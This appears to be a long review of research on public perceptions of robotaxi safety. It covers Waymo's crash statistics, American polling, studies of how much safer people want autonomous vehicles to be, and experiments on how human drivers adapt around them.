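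Both comparisons cover only Waymo. Other operators must report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for any of them. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers cities with little or no snow. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. The comparison also covers only collisions, so it would not count incidents like those in closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's recall.

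The public mostly hears about crashes one at a time or as totals. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile had fallen and most cases were minor. A resident who reads only the headline will be right that there are more crashes to encounter, but will wrongly conclude that the cars are getting more dangerous.

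### YouGov's American poll of May 2026

YouGov surveyed 1,112 American citizens about driverless cars between 1 and 5 May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. In four of the questions, it asked which of two cars is safer.

| Which is safer? | Human-driven | Driverless | No difference | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ride in now: a car driven by an average person, or a driverless one | 65% | 7% | 12% | 15% |
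| To ride in now: a car driven by you, or a driverless one | 72% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| To encounter at a crosswalk now: a car driven by an average person, or a driverless one | 61% | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| To ride in 50 years from now: a car driven by an average person, or a driverless one | 34% | 30% | 10% | 26% |

Survey answers about crosswalks differ most from the measured record. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in about 7 crashes where human drivers would have had about 93, yet only one American in nine thought a driverless car safer to walk in front of. But respondents were judging driverless cars in general, and no such rate was available for any other company.

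YouGov also asked how safe people would feel as passengers, drivers and pedestrians. The next table combines "very safe" with "somewhat safe", and "very unsafe" with "somewhat unsafe".

| Role | With driverless cars: safe | With driverless cars: unsafe | Without them: safe | Without them: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in the car | 29% | 61% | 81% | 12% |
| Driver in a city | 31% | 58% | 69% | 21% |
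| Pedestrian in a city | 27% | 62% | 65% | 26% |

Americans expect to feel about equally unsafe around driverless cars as passengers, drivers or pedestrians. Around human drivers, how safe they feel depends on the role. Four in five feel safe as passengers, but a quarter feel unsafe as pedestrians in a city with no driverless cars. Perceived safety therefore falls by 52 points for passengers when cars are driverless, compared with 38 points for drivers and for pedestrians.

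The order of the questions may have widened these gaps. Respondents rated the driverless situations immediately before the human ones, which may have encouraged them to rate the second set in contrast to the first. The wording also doesn't specify how many driverless cars the city has, so one person may picture a few robotaxis and another a city where nobody drives. Only experiments that set the AV share can distinguish these cases.

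A third of respondents were very worried about the use of driverless cars and another 36% were somewhat worried. The share who were very worried was 47% among people aged 65 and over, compared with 26% among those under 30, and 41% among women, compared with 24% among men. Most (71%) wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less. About half (51%) opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own town, while 31% supported it. Asked whether they would want to ride in a driverless car, 55% said no, 32% said yes and 4% said they already had.

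People were less pessimistic about the technology's long-run effect on road safety. If driverless cars became widespread, 34% thought more people would be killed or injured in traffic, 21% thought fewer, 16% expected no difference and 29% were unsure. So at least 31% thought an average person's car is safer to ride in now than a driverless one, yet did not expect driverless cars to increase casualties. Many of them probably assume the cars will improve. Of those surveyed, 38% considered driverless cars safer than five years ago and 22% less safe, while 51% expected them to be safer in 50 years than now and 13% less safe. Just over half (54%) thought the cars would definitely or probably become widespread.

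Half expected driverless cars to harm people's driving skill, and 43% expected harm to the job market. A quarter expected a positive effect on congestion and 28% a negative one. The drawbacks of driverless taxis that people picked most often were malfunctions and job losses (59% each), difficulty with unexpected situations (53%), the lack of human help (49%) and confusion over liability after a crash (40%). The advantage they picked most often was not having to tip (45%). Only 17% picked fewer accidents, the advantage that the companies advertise most.

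### Drivers, pedestrians and cyclists

In the survey after its 2016 one, before any robotaxi service had opened to the public, AAA asked drivers how safe they would feel sharing the road with a self-driving vehicle. According to Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*, 54% would feel less safe, 34% said it would make no difference and 10% would feel safer. Women were more likely than men to feel less safe (58% compared with 49%), and baby boomers more likely than millennials (60% compared with 41%).

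The AAA and YouGov results are compatible, although the polls were taken nine years apart. In YouGov's poll, at least 38% of people would feel safe driving in a city without driverless cars but not in one with them. AAA's figure is higher partly because it includes people who would feel a little less safe but still safe enough. AAA also let respondents say that the vehicle would make no difference, and a third did. YouGov's ratings can't show how many people hold this view.

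Pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh were more positive. In 2021, while companies were testing AVs on the city's streets, its transportation department surveyed more than 1,200 people who walked or cycled there and asked them to rate AV safety from 1 to 5. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) gives averages for 787 people, which work out at about 3.7, well above the middle of the scale.

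Safety ratings rose with familiarity. Among car owners, those who called themselves extremely familiar with the technology gave AVs 4.0, and those not familiar at all gave 2.8. Younger respondents rated AVs as safer than older ones did, and people who had shared the road with AVs as cyclists rated them higher than people who had not. Respondents were most comfortable where there was infrastructure for both pedestrians and cyclists. But a regression model that predicted ratings from respondents' characteristics and circumstances was typically off by about 1.1 points on a scale that spans four, so these factors are poor predictors of any one person's view.

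The difference between Pittsburgh's 3.7 and YouGov's 27% is not good evidence that exposure makes people more favorable to AVs. The test cars in Pittsburgh had someone behind the wheel, the respondents were disproportionately aged 25 to 44, and people interested enough to answer a survey about AVs may have liked them already. The sample also poorly represents people who only walk or cycle, because about 94% of those in Bedekar's averages owned a car. The 44 people without a car gave AVs a lower average of 3.3, but the difference is uncertain because the group is so small.

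*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed AVs more favourably than regular drivers did. Human drivers' mistakes hurt these groups most, so they have more to gain from a better driver. YouGov found no such difference, and neither did the Bay Area survey, where pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had never ridden in an AV trusted AVs about equally. However, YouGov asked the same people to imagine each role in turn, which is different from asking someone who cycles to work every day.

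### Why equal safety is not enough

Researchers have examined in several studies how much safer than a human driver an AV would have to be for people to accept it. Peng Liu and colleagues used an expressed-preference method, asking people directly which levels of risk they would accept instead of inferring this from their behavior. Claims Journal's *Self-Driving Cars Need to Reduce Traffic Deaths by at Least 75%* (2018) reported their main finding, that the public would want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. If people cared only about the chance of being hurt, they would accept an AV as soon as it was slightly safer than a human driver.

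Insurance Journal (2018) reported a far stricter standard from the same study. Half of the respondents would accept a death rate from self-driving vehicles of 1/350 of the global traffic death rate, which is 17.4 per 100,000 people a year. In a country with the population of the United States, that would mean about 170 deaths a year, compared with the estimated 36,640 US traffic deaths in 2025.

Liu and colleagues turned these answers into three bands. A self-driving car is unacceptable if it is less safe than a human driver, tolerable if it is four to five times as safe, and broadly acceptable if it is about a hundred times as safe. The multiples of 5 and 350 differ so much because the larger one compares a risk that people would accept in a questionnaire with one that they already live with, and few people would agree to today's death toll if asked. The multiple of four to five is more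 useful because it compares AVs with human drivers.

*Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, a later paper by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports four studies in China and South Korea. Participants in both countries again wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In two of the studies, the researchers described a self-driving vehicle and a human-driven one with the same safety performance, and participants still accepted less risk from the self-driving one. Ignorance of the safety record therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least for participants who believed the description.

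In three preregistered studies with a total of 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021, *How safe is safe enough?*) similarly found that people required a higher level of safety when an AV was driving them than when a human was. The researchers called these standards "potentially unrealistically high" and found that the biases behind them were hard to shift.

By some measures, Waymo has already reached the fivefold safety improvement that people ask for. Human drivers would have had 5.6 times as many injury crashes by Waymo's count, and about 5.3 times as many by IIHS's. IIHS's multiple for all police-reportable crashes is only 3.2, and nobody can yet calculate a reliable one for deaths, the risk that Liu's respondents considered. Even so, if the public wanted only a fivefold improvement, polls should show acceptance of Waymo rising faster than they do. Perhaps most people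 have not heard the figures or do not believe them, or perhaps their reluctance never depended on the multiple they gave on a questionnaire.

### The proposed causes

Most drivers think they drive better than average. Shariff and colleagues found that people overestimate how safely they drive, and that those who rate themselves higher demand more safety from an AV. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* reviews two related studies. Nees (2019) argued that "safer than the average driver" is an unpersuasive slogan because most people do not see themselves as average. Agarwal and De Freitas (2024) found that people want less automation for themselves than for others, and attributed this to people's high opinion of their own driving, because people rated the AV's abilities the same in both cases.

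This effect explains only part of the resistance. In YouGov's poll, 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer than a driverless one, but 65% still said the same of a car driven by an average person.

Psychologists have also found that people fear some hazards more than their death tolls would suggest. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes the standard account, which dates back to Paul Slovic's work in 1987. A hazard seems riskier when it is new, when people feel they cannot control it, and when it inspires dread, as a plane crash does more than a fall at home. An AV is new and takes control away from its passenger, while ordinary traffic is familiar and drivers feel in control of it.

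There is stronger evidence that distrust shapes people's views of self-driving vehicles than that dread does. When Liu and colleagues matched self-driving and human-driven vehicles for safety, participants' lower trust in the self-driving one accounted for their lower acceptance of its risk, but their stronger negative feelings did not. Rafe and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew survey of 5,255 Americans, whom they sorted into four groups by their views of AI, from "Moderate Skeptics" to "Extreme Alarm". More alarmed groups saw more danger in speeding, drunk driving and other local hazards, but whether a group thought AI would drive better than people depended on its trust in AI, not its level of alarm.

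Loss of control does not explain why pedestrians expect to feel unsafe around autonomous vehicles or why people prefer a human taxi driver, since neither pedestrians nor taxi passengers control the car. But passengers may feel that a human driver, unlike a computer, shares their interest in arriving alive.

Reminding people how badly humans drive may do little to win support for AI drivers, because many Americans are already concerned. In 2024, 49% told Pew that people in their area were driving less safely than five years before, and 78% called drivers' phone use a major local problem. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* tested whether such concern makes people favour AI drivers. Concern was associated with a slightly better opinion of AI driving, but also with less enthusiasm for AI in general, which lowers opinions of AI driving. The two nearly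 cancelled out.

### Is the public being irrational?

Shariff and colleagues attribute the demand for extra safety to bias and warn that it could delay a technology that saves lives. From there it is a short step to calling the public irrational. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Robotaxis injure people less often per mile than human drivers do.
2. A person is therefore at less risk from a robotaxi than from the human driver who would take its place.
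3. A rational person who can choose between two otherwise equal cars chooses the less risky one.
4. Most people would choose the human driver, and would keep doing so until the robotaxi was several times safer.

Good evidence supports the claim that Waymo's robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. For other companies that claim is a guess, and whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths is still unsettled for every company. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* gives the US traffic death rate as about 1.35 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive roughly 220 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Brookings also cites an estimate by Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that a fleet beats that rate would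 take about 600 million miles without a death, more than twice the distance Waymo had driven by June. These figures are rough because the national rates include freeways and country roads, but they show why a cautious person might not consider the question settled.

Even a settled average would not show each person which car is safer for them. The average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, who cause far more than their share of the deaths. If one driver in ten is five times as dangerous as the rest, then nine in ten really are safer than average. Koopman's estimate implies that a sober, alert driver is about 2.7 times as safe as the average, so an AV would need to be 2.7 times as safe as the average just to match them. A careful driver who wants an AV to be 1.5 times as safe as they are is therefore asking for about four times the average, so on these figures a demand for four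 or five times is hardly extreme.

Pedestrians cannot make this argument. They don't choose who drives the car approaching the crosswalk, and that driver may well be drunk, so the average driver is the right comparison for them. The same is true for anyone who shares the road with other people's cars and for most taxi passengers. Confidence in their own driving therefore does not explain why 61% of people preferred to meet an average person's car at a crosswalk.

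The premise that the cars are otherwise equal leaves out who is held responsible for harm. A driver who kills someone may lose a licence or go to prison, while a robotaxi company may pay a settlement and continue operating. Cruise also gave investigators a false report. A person can reasonably want a lower risk from a party that is harder to hold responsible. One driver's mistake affects the cars nearby, but a software error can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, as when passengers were stranded in Wuhan. A past crash rate is of little use in judging the risk of such a failure if it has not happened yet.

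*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that a lower rate of severe harm is only a starting point. Robotaxis that block fire engines or drive past stopped school buses create danger even when nobody gets hurt, and the public has legitimate grounds to object. Crash statistics do not record the delay to the fire engine. The vehicles' novelty can also justify asking for a margin of safety. Their record is short and their software keeps changing, so a margin is a sensible allowance for what nobody has yet observed, although the margin people ask for should shrink as the miles accumulate.

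YouGov asked which car is safer to ride in, which is a question of fact. A Phoenix resident who thinks an average person's car is less likely to hurt them than a Waymo is probably wrong, even if their worries about accountability are reasonable. But someone who has never seen the figures, and has seen video of robotaxis doing strange things, is misinformed or uninformed rather than irrational. An irrational person would see the figures, accept them and still draw the wrong conclusion. The studies with matched safety records come closest to testing for this, but even there participants may have doubted that the two records were equal.

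Refusing to ride in an AV is also different from wanting AVs banned. People need no more justification for refusing a ride than for refusing to fly. Keeping AVs off the roads until they are a hundred times as safe would put the risks of waiting on other people, including the pedestrians whom human drivers hit in the meantime. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That holds only if the early cars really are safer and their failures do not provoke a backlash that delays the better ones.

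Shariff and colleagues proposed that advocates of AVs may be wrong to emphasise safety so much, because the level people demand is so hard to reach. The American survey also suggests this, since 42% would still refuse a robotaxi they had been told to imagine as completely safe. Making AVs six or seven times as safe as human drivers would not change these people's minds, but a cheaper fare or a shorter wait might.

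## What drivers notice and do when they meet an autonomous vehicle

YouGov asked Americans how safe they would feel driving in a city with driverless cars, and most of them had to imagine it. Other researchers put a person at the wheel, have an AV merge, brake, turn or drive past, and compare the person's reactions with how people react to a human-driven vehicle.

Drivers may react to the way an AV moves, for example if it holds an exact speed or hesitates at a junction. They may also react to knowing that it is an AV, however it moves. They can only know this if the AV is recognisable, meaning that other road users can tell it from a human-driven vehicle by a sticker, a colour or the sensors on its roof.

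When people drive differently because AVs are around them, the change is called behavioural adaptation, though the term usually covers only unintended changes. For example, if a city allowed AVs in order to calm its traffic, other drivers cutting in front of the AVs would count as adaptation, but slowing down behind them would not, because the city intended that effect.

### Merging with an unannounced AV

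In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) studied 20 people in pairs at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, the participants drove towards a point where a merging lane joins a highway. Each did this 40 times, half from the highway and half from the merging lane. In half of the runs, the other participant drove the other car. In the rest, a computer drove it, using a well-known algorithm that predicts how a human driver will respond and plans around the prediction. The researchers told participants that they would only ever meet each other, and painted the computer's cars green and grey without mentioning the colours.

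The AV did about as well as a human driver by the usual engineering measures. Collisions ended 3% of the runs with the AV and 1% of the runs with a human. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 14 collisions the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants spent longer looking at the other car when it was the AV. They also used buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt throughout each run, and at the end of the merge they felt safe less often and unsafe more often with the AV. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 said that cars of different colours had behaved differently. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", another complained of "abrupt speed changes", and a third called the green and grey cars "aggressive, reckless". Seven of the 13 said they had become more careful around the cars they found odd, and five said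 they had taken the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead.

Participants believed that a person was driving every car, so prejudice against AVs can't explain these complaints. A few may have guessed otherwise, since most were students and researchers at Delft who knew the field. The questionnaire also asked whether the colours differed, which encourages people to find a difference. The researchers treated longer looking as a sign of mental effort, but they measured total looking time, which would also rise if a merge took longer to settle.

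The results concern one algorithm, which the team had to retune for the simulator, and they are weak evidence of how Waymo's cars merge. But they show that an AV can avoid most collisions and still unsettle the drivers around it. Developers rarely check for this. According to Scarì and colleagues, most test their algorithms against simulated drivers or a handful of people, and this algorithm's original tests involved eight participants who saw the road from above.

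### Who goes first at a junction

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, studied junctions without traffic lights, where two drivers who arrive together have to work out who goes first. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City, with an average age of 27, drove through such junctions in virtual reality. They knew that the other car was an AV. It matched their speed on the approach so that both cars arrived at about the same moment, and then behaved in one of three ways:

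- The responsive AV kept deciding whether to go or wait, using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.
- The "yield" AV slowed to a crawl, kept rolling until it reached the junction, and then drove through.
- The "non-yield" AV drove straight through.

Each participant met a responsive AV, a yield AV and a non-yield AV at four kinds of junction, and rated their hesitance, relaxation and stress after each encounter. The responsive AV was the least stressful and most relaxing at every kind of junction. Stress ratings were about half a point higher for the yield AV than for the responsive AV, and about 0.8 points higher for the non-yield AV. The AV's behaviour accounted for 15 to 18% of the variation in stress and relaxation that the other factors left unexplained, but only 2.5% for hesitance. Participants reported hesitating most with the yield AV, and no more with the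 non-yield AV than with the responsive one.

Participants' comments suggest why. Twenty called the non-yield AV aggressive, but one of the others found it easy to deal with because it was clearly going to go. The yield AV left people unsure what to do. "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not," said one, and another described it as "pushy aggressive", like drivers who inch forward to hurry others along. Most said only that the responsive AV was fine.

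The yield AV imitated a courteous driver poorly, because it never stopped to let the other person through. A car that stopped well short of the junction might have scored better, so the study is not good evidence that drivers dislike being given way to. It does show that slow, cautious movement can confuse people more than rude driving does.

Drivers' idea of who has priority also differed from the law. In New York, when two cars arrive together, the driver on the left must yield to the one on the right. When asked what decides whether they yield, 46 of the 50 drivers said who arrived first and 36 said whether the other car was turning, while only four mentioned the rule. An AV that followed the rule exactly would often surprise the drivers it met.

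Drivers can find an AV's behavior familiar and still find it stressful. One participant gave the AV that did not yield the highest rating for familiarity because it drove like people in New York, but rated the encounter very stressful.

### Following an AV that brakes hard

Wang, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020) at Oregon State University measured drivers' stress in *Integrating Driving Simulator Experiment Data with a Multi-Agent Connected Automated Vehicles Simulation*. Sensors on two fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Thirty-six people sat in a full car cab and followed vehicles along a simulated highway. Some of the vehicles had "Self-Driving" written on the back. The vehicle ahead braked hard to a stop twice, once when it was an autonomous vehicle and once when it was an ordinary car.

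Skin conductance peaked 70% more often per minute when the ordinary car braked. This figure is based on only 21 people, because weak wireless signals spoiled the data for the other 15. The researchers counted peaks only during the seconds from the start of the braking until the car ahead had stopped, so one extra peak greatly changes a person's rate per minute.

Wang and colleagues point out that the lower stress drivers feel behind a braking AV may be a risk, since a driver who reacts less strongly may be more likely to run into it. In their experiment, six people hit the AV and four hit the ordinary car, a difference far too small to show whether this is true. All six who hit the AV blamed themselves, while two of the four who hit the ordinary car blamed the car. A larger test would be worthwhile because Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller in front-to-rear collisions than in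 any other type of injury crash.

The drivers also followed AVs more closely than ordinary cars. Their time headway, the number of seconds between their car and the one ahead, was 9% shorter behind an AV. It was 18% shorter for drivers under 35 and 2% longer for older drivers. At 65 miles per hour, cutting a headway of 2.5 seconds by 18% brings the cars about 13 metres closer.

It is unclear whether the drivers were responding to the AV label or to how the AVs drove. The AVs held their speed perfectly, while the speed of the ordinary cars varied by up to five miles per hour. A sensible driver might follow a steadier car more closely, whether or not it was labelled as an AV. The age result is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers chose the dividing line after noticing that none of the older participants felt unconcerned behind an AV, whereas 38% of the younger ones did. Choosing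 a cut-off from the data tends to exaggerate the difference between groups, and with an average age of 27, the study had few older drivers.

### The shortest gap a driver will take

A driver waiting to join a main road lets gaps in the traffic pass until one seems long enough. The critical gap is the shortest gap, in seconds, that the driver would take, so a smaller critical gap means bolder driving.

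Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, studied drivers' reactions on a real road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Eighteen men drove their own cars, and the same professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius past them every time. On some runs the team disguised the Prius as an AV with a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. He drove the same way with and without the disguise, so any difference in participants' behavior should come from what they believed about the car.

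As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, participants lowered a hand at the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of it. They then followed it for about a kilometre and overtook it when it slowed down. The smallest gap they would accept, known as the critical gap, was significantly smaller for the AV than for the human-driven car. They also pulled back in closer to the AV after overtaking, but they followed it no more closely and left it the same space to the side while passing.

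Soni and colleagues' explanation is that a driver who moves in front of another car relies on that car to keep the distance, while a driver who follows or passes controls the distance himself. On this account, participants drove less cautiously only where the AV would have to keep the distance. The results call for caution, though, because participants lowered a hand instead of pulling out, which is much less frightening. The satellite positioning was also accurate only to about four metres, which a car covers in roughly a quarter of a second at 60 km/h, so the team could have missed small changes in following distance.

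Before the last three AV runs, the team gave half the men a note saying that the AV drove very safely and could predict what others would do. The other half read that it could not always detect its surroundings. After the reassuring note, the average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, the gap after overtaking fell from 1.7 to 1.3 seconds, and trust ratings rose from 7.9 to 8.4. The warning had no significant effect. Participants said they still felt safe because a person was sitting in the AV, ready to take over. The men who got the reassuring note had started with larger critical gaps than the others (8.8 seconds versus 6.7), so their gaps had more room to shrink.

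In a later study from the same research programme, *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) put 95 drivers in a simulator. Each drove along a motorway and a regional road, then joined a main road at three T-junctions. Half of the other vehicles were AVs, which were yellow in some drives and looked like the rest of the traffic in others. One group of participants met "defensive" AVs, another "aggressive" ones, and a third a mixture.

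The name "aggressive" is misleading, because those AVs kept to the speed limit and stayed 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front, as long as the longest gap that any simulated human driver kept. The defensive AVs stayed 3.5 seconds behind. At the junctions, gaps of 3 to 10 seconds were drawn at random in the same way for all vehicles, so participants could learn an AV's driving style only on the way there. The table gives the average critical gaps at the junctions, in seconds.

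| The driver pulled out in front of | AVs that kept 3.5 seconds | AVs that kept 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable AV | 6.15 | 6.86 |
| A human-driven vehicle, where the AVs were recognisable | 6.66 | 6.69 |
| Any vehicle, where the AVs looked like the rest | 6.53 | 6.31 |

In traffic without AVs, the average gap was 6.43 seconds. Drivers who could identify the AVs were bolder in front of the very cautious ones and warier in front of the less cautious ones. When the AVs looked like other cars, the pattern reversed, but that difference was barely statistically significant. The test assumes independent observations, but the 948 gaps came from 95 people, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

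### Longer waits on the side road

Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, used the choices of these drivers to calculate how AVs would affect a whole junction. They first fitted formulas for the probability that a driver takes a gap. For traffic with the AVs that kept 3.5 seconds, the probability of taking a gap of *g* seconds was

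1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.83 − 0.64*g*))

which gives 27% for a six-second gap and 57% for an eight-second one. The formula contains nothing about whether the approaching vehicle was an AV, because adding that did not improve it enough to be worth including. So in this analysis, drivers did not treat the most cautious AVs differently from other vehicles, which weakens the 2022 finding that they were bolder in front of them.

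For the AVs that kept 1.5 seconds, the formula did include appearance. A driver the team classed as anxious had a 3% chance of taking a four-second gap in front of a recognisable AV and a 9% chance in front of a human-driven vehicle. The order reversed for gaps above 6.9 seconds, and at eight seconds the chances were 48% for the AV and 37% for the human-driven vehicle. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

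The team then used these formulas to simulate traffic at one T-junction, with 600 vehicles an hour on the main road and 200 on the side road. When 75% of main-road vehicles were AVs that kept a 1.5-second gap, the typical side-road driver waited about 92 seconds if the AVs looked like other cars and about 167 seconds if they were recognisable. Main-road vehicles gained or lost at most about a second.

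In this case, the delay was 76% longer with behavioural adaptation than without it, so a forecast that ignored adaptation would have been far too low. For the AVs that kept a 3.5-second gap, adaptation changed the delay by no more than 10%. However, the simulated drivers were as choosy about gaps after two minutes of waiting as they were on arrival. Real drivers would probably start to take shorter gaps, so the real delays might be shorter and the risks greater. The formulas also came from drivers who had seen traffic that was half AVs, but the team applied them to shares of 25% and 75%.

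### Do cautious AVs invite exploitation?

Drivers who force their way into traffic risk a collision if the other driver doesn't brake. An AV built to avoid every collision removes much of that risk. If drivers know this and can recognise the AV, the argument goes, they will cut in front of it more often, leaving it waiting. Wang and colleagues cite a game-theory model of a junction, by Fox and colleagues, in which quicker solutions came with a higher risk of collision. An AV that accepted no risk would then always have to wait.

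The Delft field test supports this argument, since the men were bolder only in front of the AV. So does a German simulator study by Trende and colleagues, reviewed by Soni and colleagues. When its 17 drivers were in a hurry, they were more likely to take a gap in front of an AV than in front of a human-driven car, although both kinds of car drove alike. The researchers had told them that the AVs would avoid collisions. In a 2022 study by Ma and Zhang, people watched videos of traffic and said what they would do. Aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to take advantage of AVs, although they felt more anxious around them. Defensive drivers treated AVs no differently.

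Not all results suggest that drivers take advantage of AVs. In a simulator study for GATEway, a British project on automated vehicles, drivers pulled into smaller gaps at junctions when there were more AVs in the traffic. But Thornton (2017) reported that they did not necessarily pull out in front of AVs more readily than in front of human-driven cars, which looks like a general change in driving rather than a response to AVs in particular. In the New York study, the slow-rolling AV made people more hesitant. Drivers can take advantage of an AV only if they are sure it will give way, and they can't be sure when a cautious AV is hard to read.

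On balance, the evidence supports only the claim that some drivers, especially when they are in a hurry or have heard that AVs always stop, will leave an AV less room than they would leave a human driver. Nobody in these experiments had weeks to learn how far they could push an AV. Drivers seem most likely to exploit AVs more with that kind of practice. The Delft field test showed a hint of this, as drivers who followed the AV for a while before overtaking pulled back in closer to it from one run to the next.

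Drivers who leave an AV a shorter gap are also not always exploiting it. If the AV reacts faster than a person, they can do this without making anyone less safe. Knowing whether the AV had to brake would settle the matter, but the Delft field test could not measure that because nobody pulled out.

### What a label changes

The main experiments differ in whether participants could recognise the AV and whether it moved differently from a human-driven car.

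| Study | Could drivers recognise the AV? | Did it move differently? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarì and colleagues, merging | No | Yes | Drivers felt less safe and looked at it longer |
| Soni and colleagues, field test | Yes | No | Smaller critical gaps, same following distance |
| Wang and colleagues, following | Yes | Yes | Shorter headway, fewer signs of stress |
| Yang and colleagues, junctions | Yes | Yes, in three ways | The responsive AV was least stressful |

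The AVs' movement alone made people uneasy in the merging study, while drivers in the field test became bolder when the only cue was a label. Either could explain the Oregon result. However, in a simulator study by Fuest and colleagues, which Soni and colleagues also cite, labelling the AVs did not change how people drove or what they thought.

How drivers respond to a label on an AV probably depends on what they already expect of AVs. A sticker means little to someone with no opinion of AVs, and more to someone who has just read that they drive very safely. In the Delft simulator, drivers treated recognisable AVs differently depending on how the AVs had driven earlier in the same trip. A legal requirement to label AVs is therefore hard to judge in advance. A label could help drivers predict that a car will stop for longer than a person would, but it could also show impatient drivers which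 car to cut off. The effect would depend on how the labelled cars drove, and it might change as people got to know them.

### Robotaxis on real streets

Drivers in San Francisco or Los Angeles can already recognise a Waymo by its roof sensors, and they have had far more time to adapt than anyone in a simulator. One of the New York participants had driven in San Francisco, where hills hide the cross traffic, and usually tried to let the other car go first. When the other car was a Waymo, the two "stopped and stared at each other for up to 30 seconds". Gestures and eye contact didn't help, so the participant usually went first. This driver tried to yield to the AV rather than exploit it. The account is one person's memory, but it resembles the stand-off between two robotaxis that a Chinese passenger described.

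YouGov's American poll and the Bay Area survey, both from 2026, cover drivers' general opinions rather than particular encounters. Neither shows whether a driver had recently been stuck behind a robotaxi or had one pull out in front of them.

Recordings from the sensors on Waymo's cars show how drivers behave around them, but not what those drivers think. Reddy and colleagues (2025) review several analyses of these recordings, which reach conflicting results. Wen and colleagues found that people kept shorter headways and drove more smoothly behind Waymo's cars than behind human-driven vehicles. Chunxi and colleagues, using the same dataset, found longer gaps and more uneven speeds, which they attributed to the difficulty of anticipating the AV. The studies may disagree because they counted different moments as following.

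A third analysis, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, looked at queues at traffic lights. On average, drivers stopped 1.7 metres behind a Waymo and 2.8 metres behind a human-driven car. They also set off about 0.5 seconds after a Waymo did, compared with 1.0 seconds after a human-driven car. A driver stopped in a queue can see the car ahead clearly and is in little danger, so these results may only show that Waymo's cars pull away predictably, not that people trust them at speed.

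### When a shorter gap shows trust

A driver who pulls out in front of an AV relies on it not to speed up, and could be hurt if it does. Accepting a shorter gap in front of an AV than in front of a human-driven car can therefore be evidence of trust. For a fair comparison, the same person should face both cars, and the cars should move alike, as they did in the Delft field test.

A short gap is weak evidence of trust by itself, because people differ so much in the gaps they accept in front of any car. *The interplay of personality traits with drivers' gap acceptance* reports that more agreeable people wanted longer gaps before they started a turn. Hurry and a long wait can also shorten gaps. In the Delft field test, drivers who gave higher trust ratings accepted shorter gaps in front of the AV. But among drivers with a more aggressive style, the correlation between trust and gap length was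 almost the same for the AV (−0.34) and the human-driven car (−0.33). The ratings may therefore reflect confidence in other drivers generally.

Participants in that test rated their trust in the AV and in the human-driven car about equally, yet left the AV a shorter gap. Perhaps they trusted its brakes more without trusting it more in general. Drivers need only that narrower trust to exploit an AV, and someone who cuts in front of one because they are sure it will stop may still think it should not be on the road.

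Following distance is weaker evidence of trust, because the driver behind stays in control and can respond to how steadily the car ahead moves. In Oregon, 38% of participants said they would prefer a separate lane for AVs, but participants' answers were unrelated to how closely they followed one. The best evidence that following distance can reflect trust comes from a Chinese field test by Zhao and colleagues, which measured attitudes separately. Drivers who believed in AVs followed one more closely than they followed a human-driven car, sceptics left a larger gap, and those with no strong view drove the same way behind both. Trust would produce this pattern, but only ten people took part.

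## Traffic smoothness, measured and felt

A driver who cuts in front of an AV is reacting to one car, but on a road with many AVs, the flow of traffic may matter more to them. Traffic smoothness is how little vehicles have to brake, stop and accelerate. Engineers have measured it in detail and shown that one steadily driven car can improve it, but they have seldom asked people in the other cars whether they felt a difference.

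### How engineers measure smoothness

The usual measures are how much speeds vary, how many times vehicles stop and how often they brake hard. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, took the speed *v* of every car at every moment, compared it with the average speed *v̄*, and calculated the standard deviation:

σ = √(average of (*v* − *v̄*)²)

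A car that holds 30 km/h throughout has a standard deviation of speed (σ) of zero. A car that spends half its time at 60 km/h and half at a standstill also averages 30 km/h, but its σ is 30 km/h.

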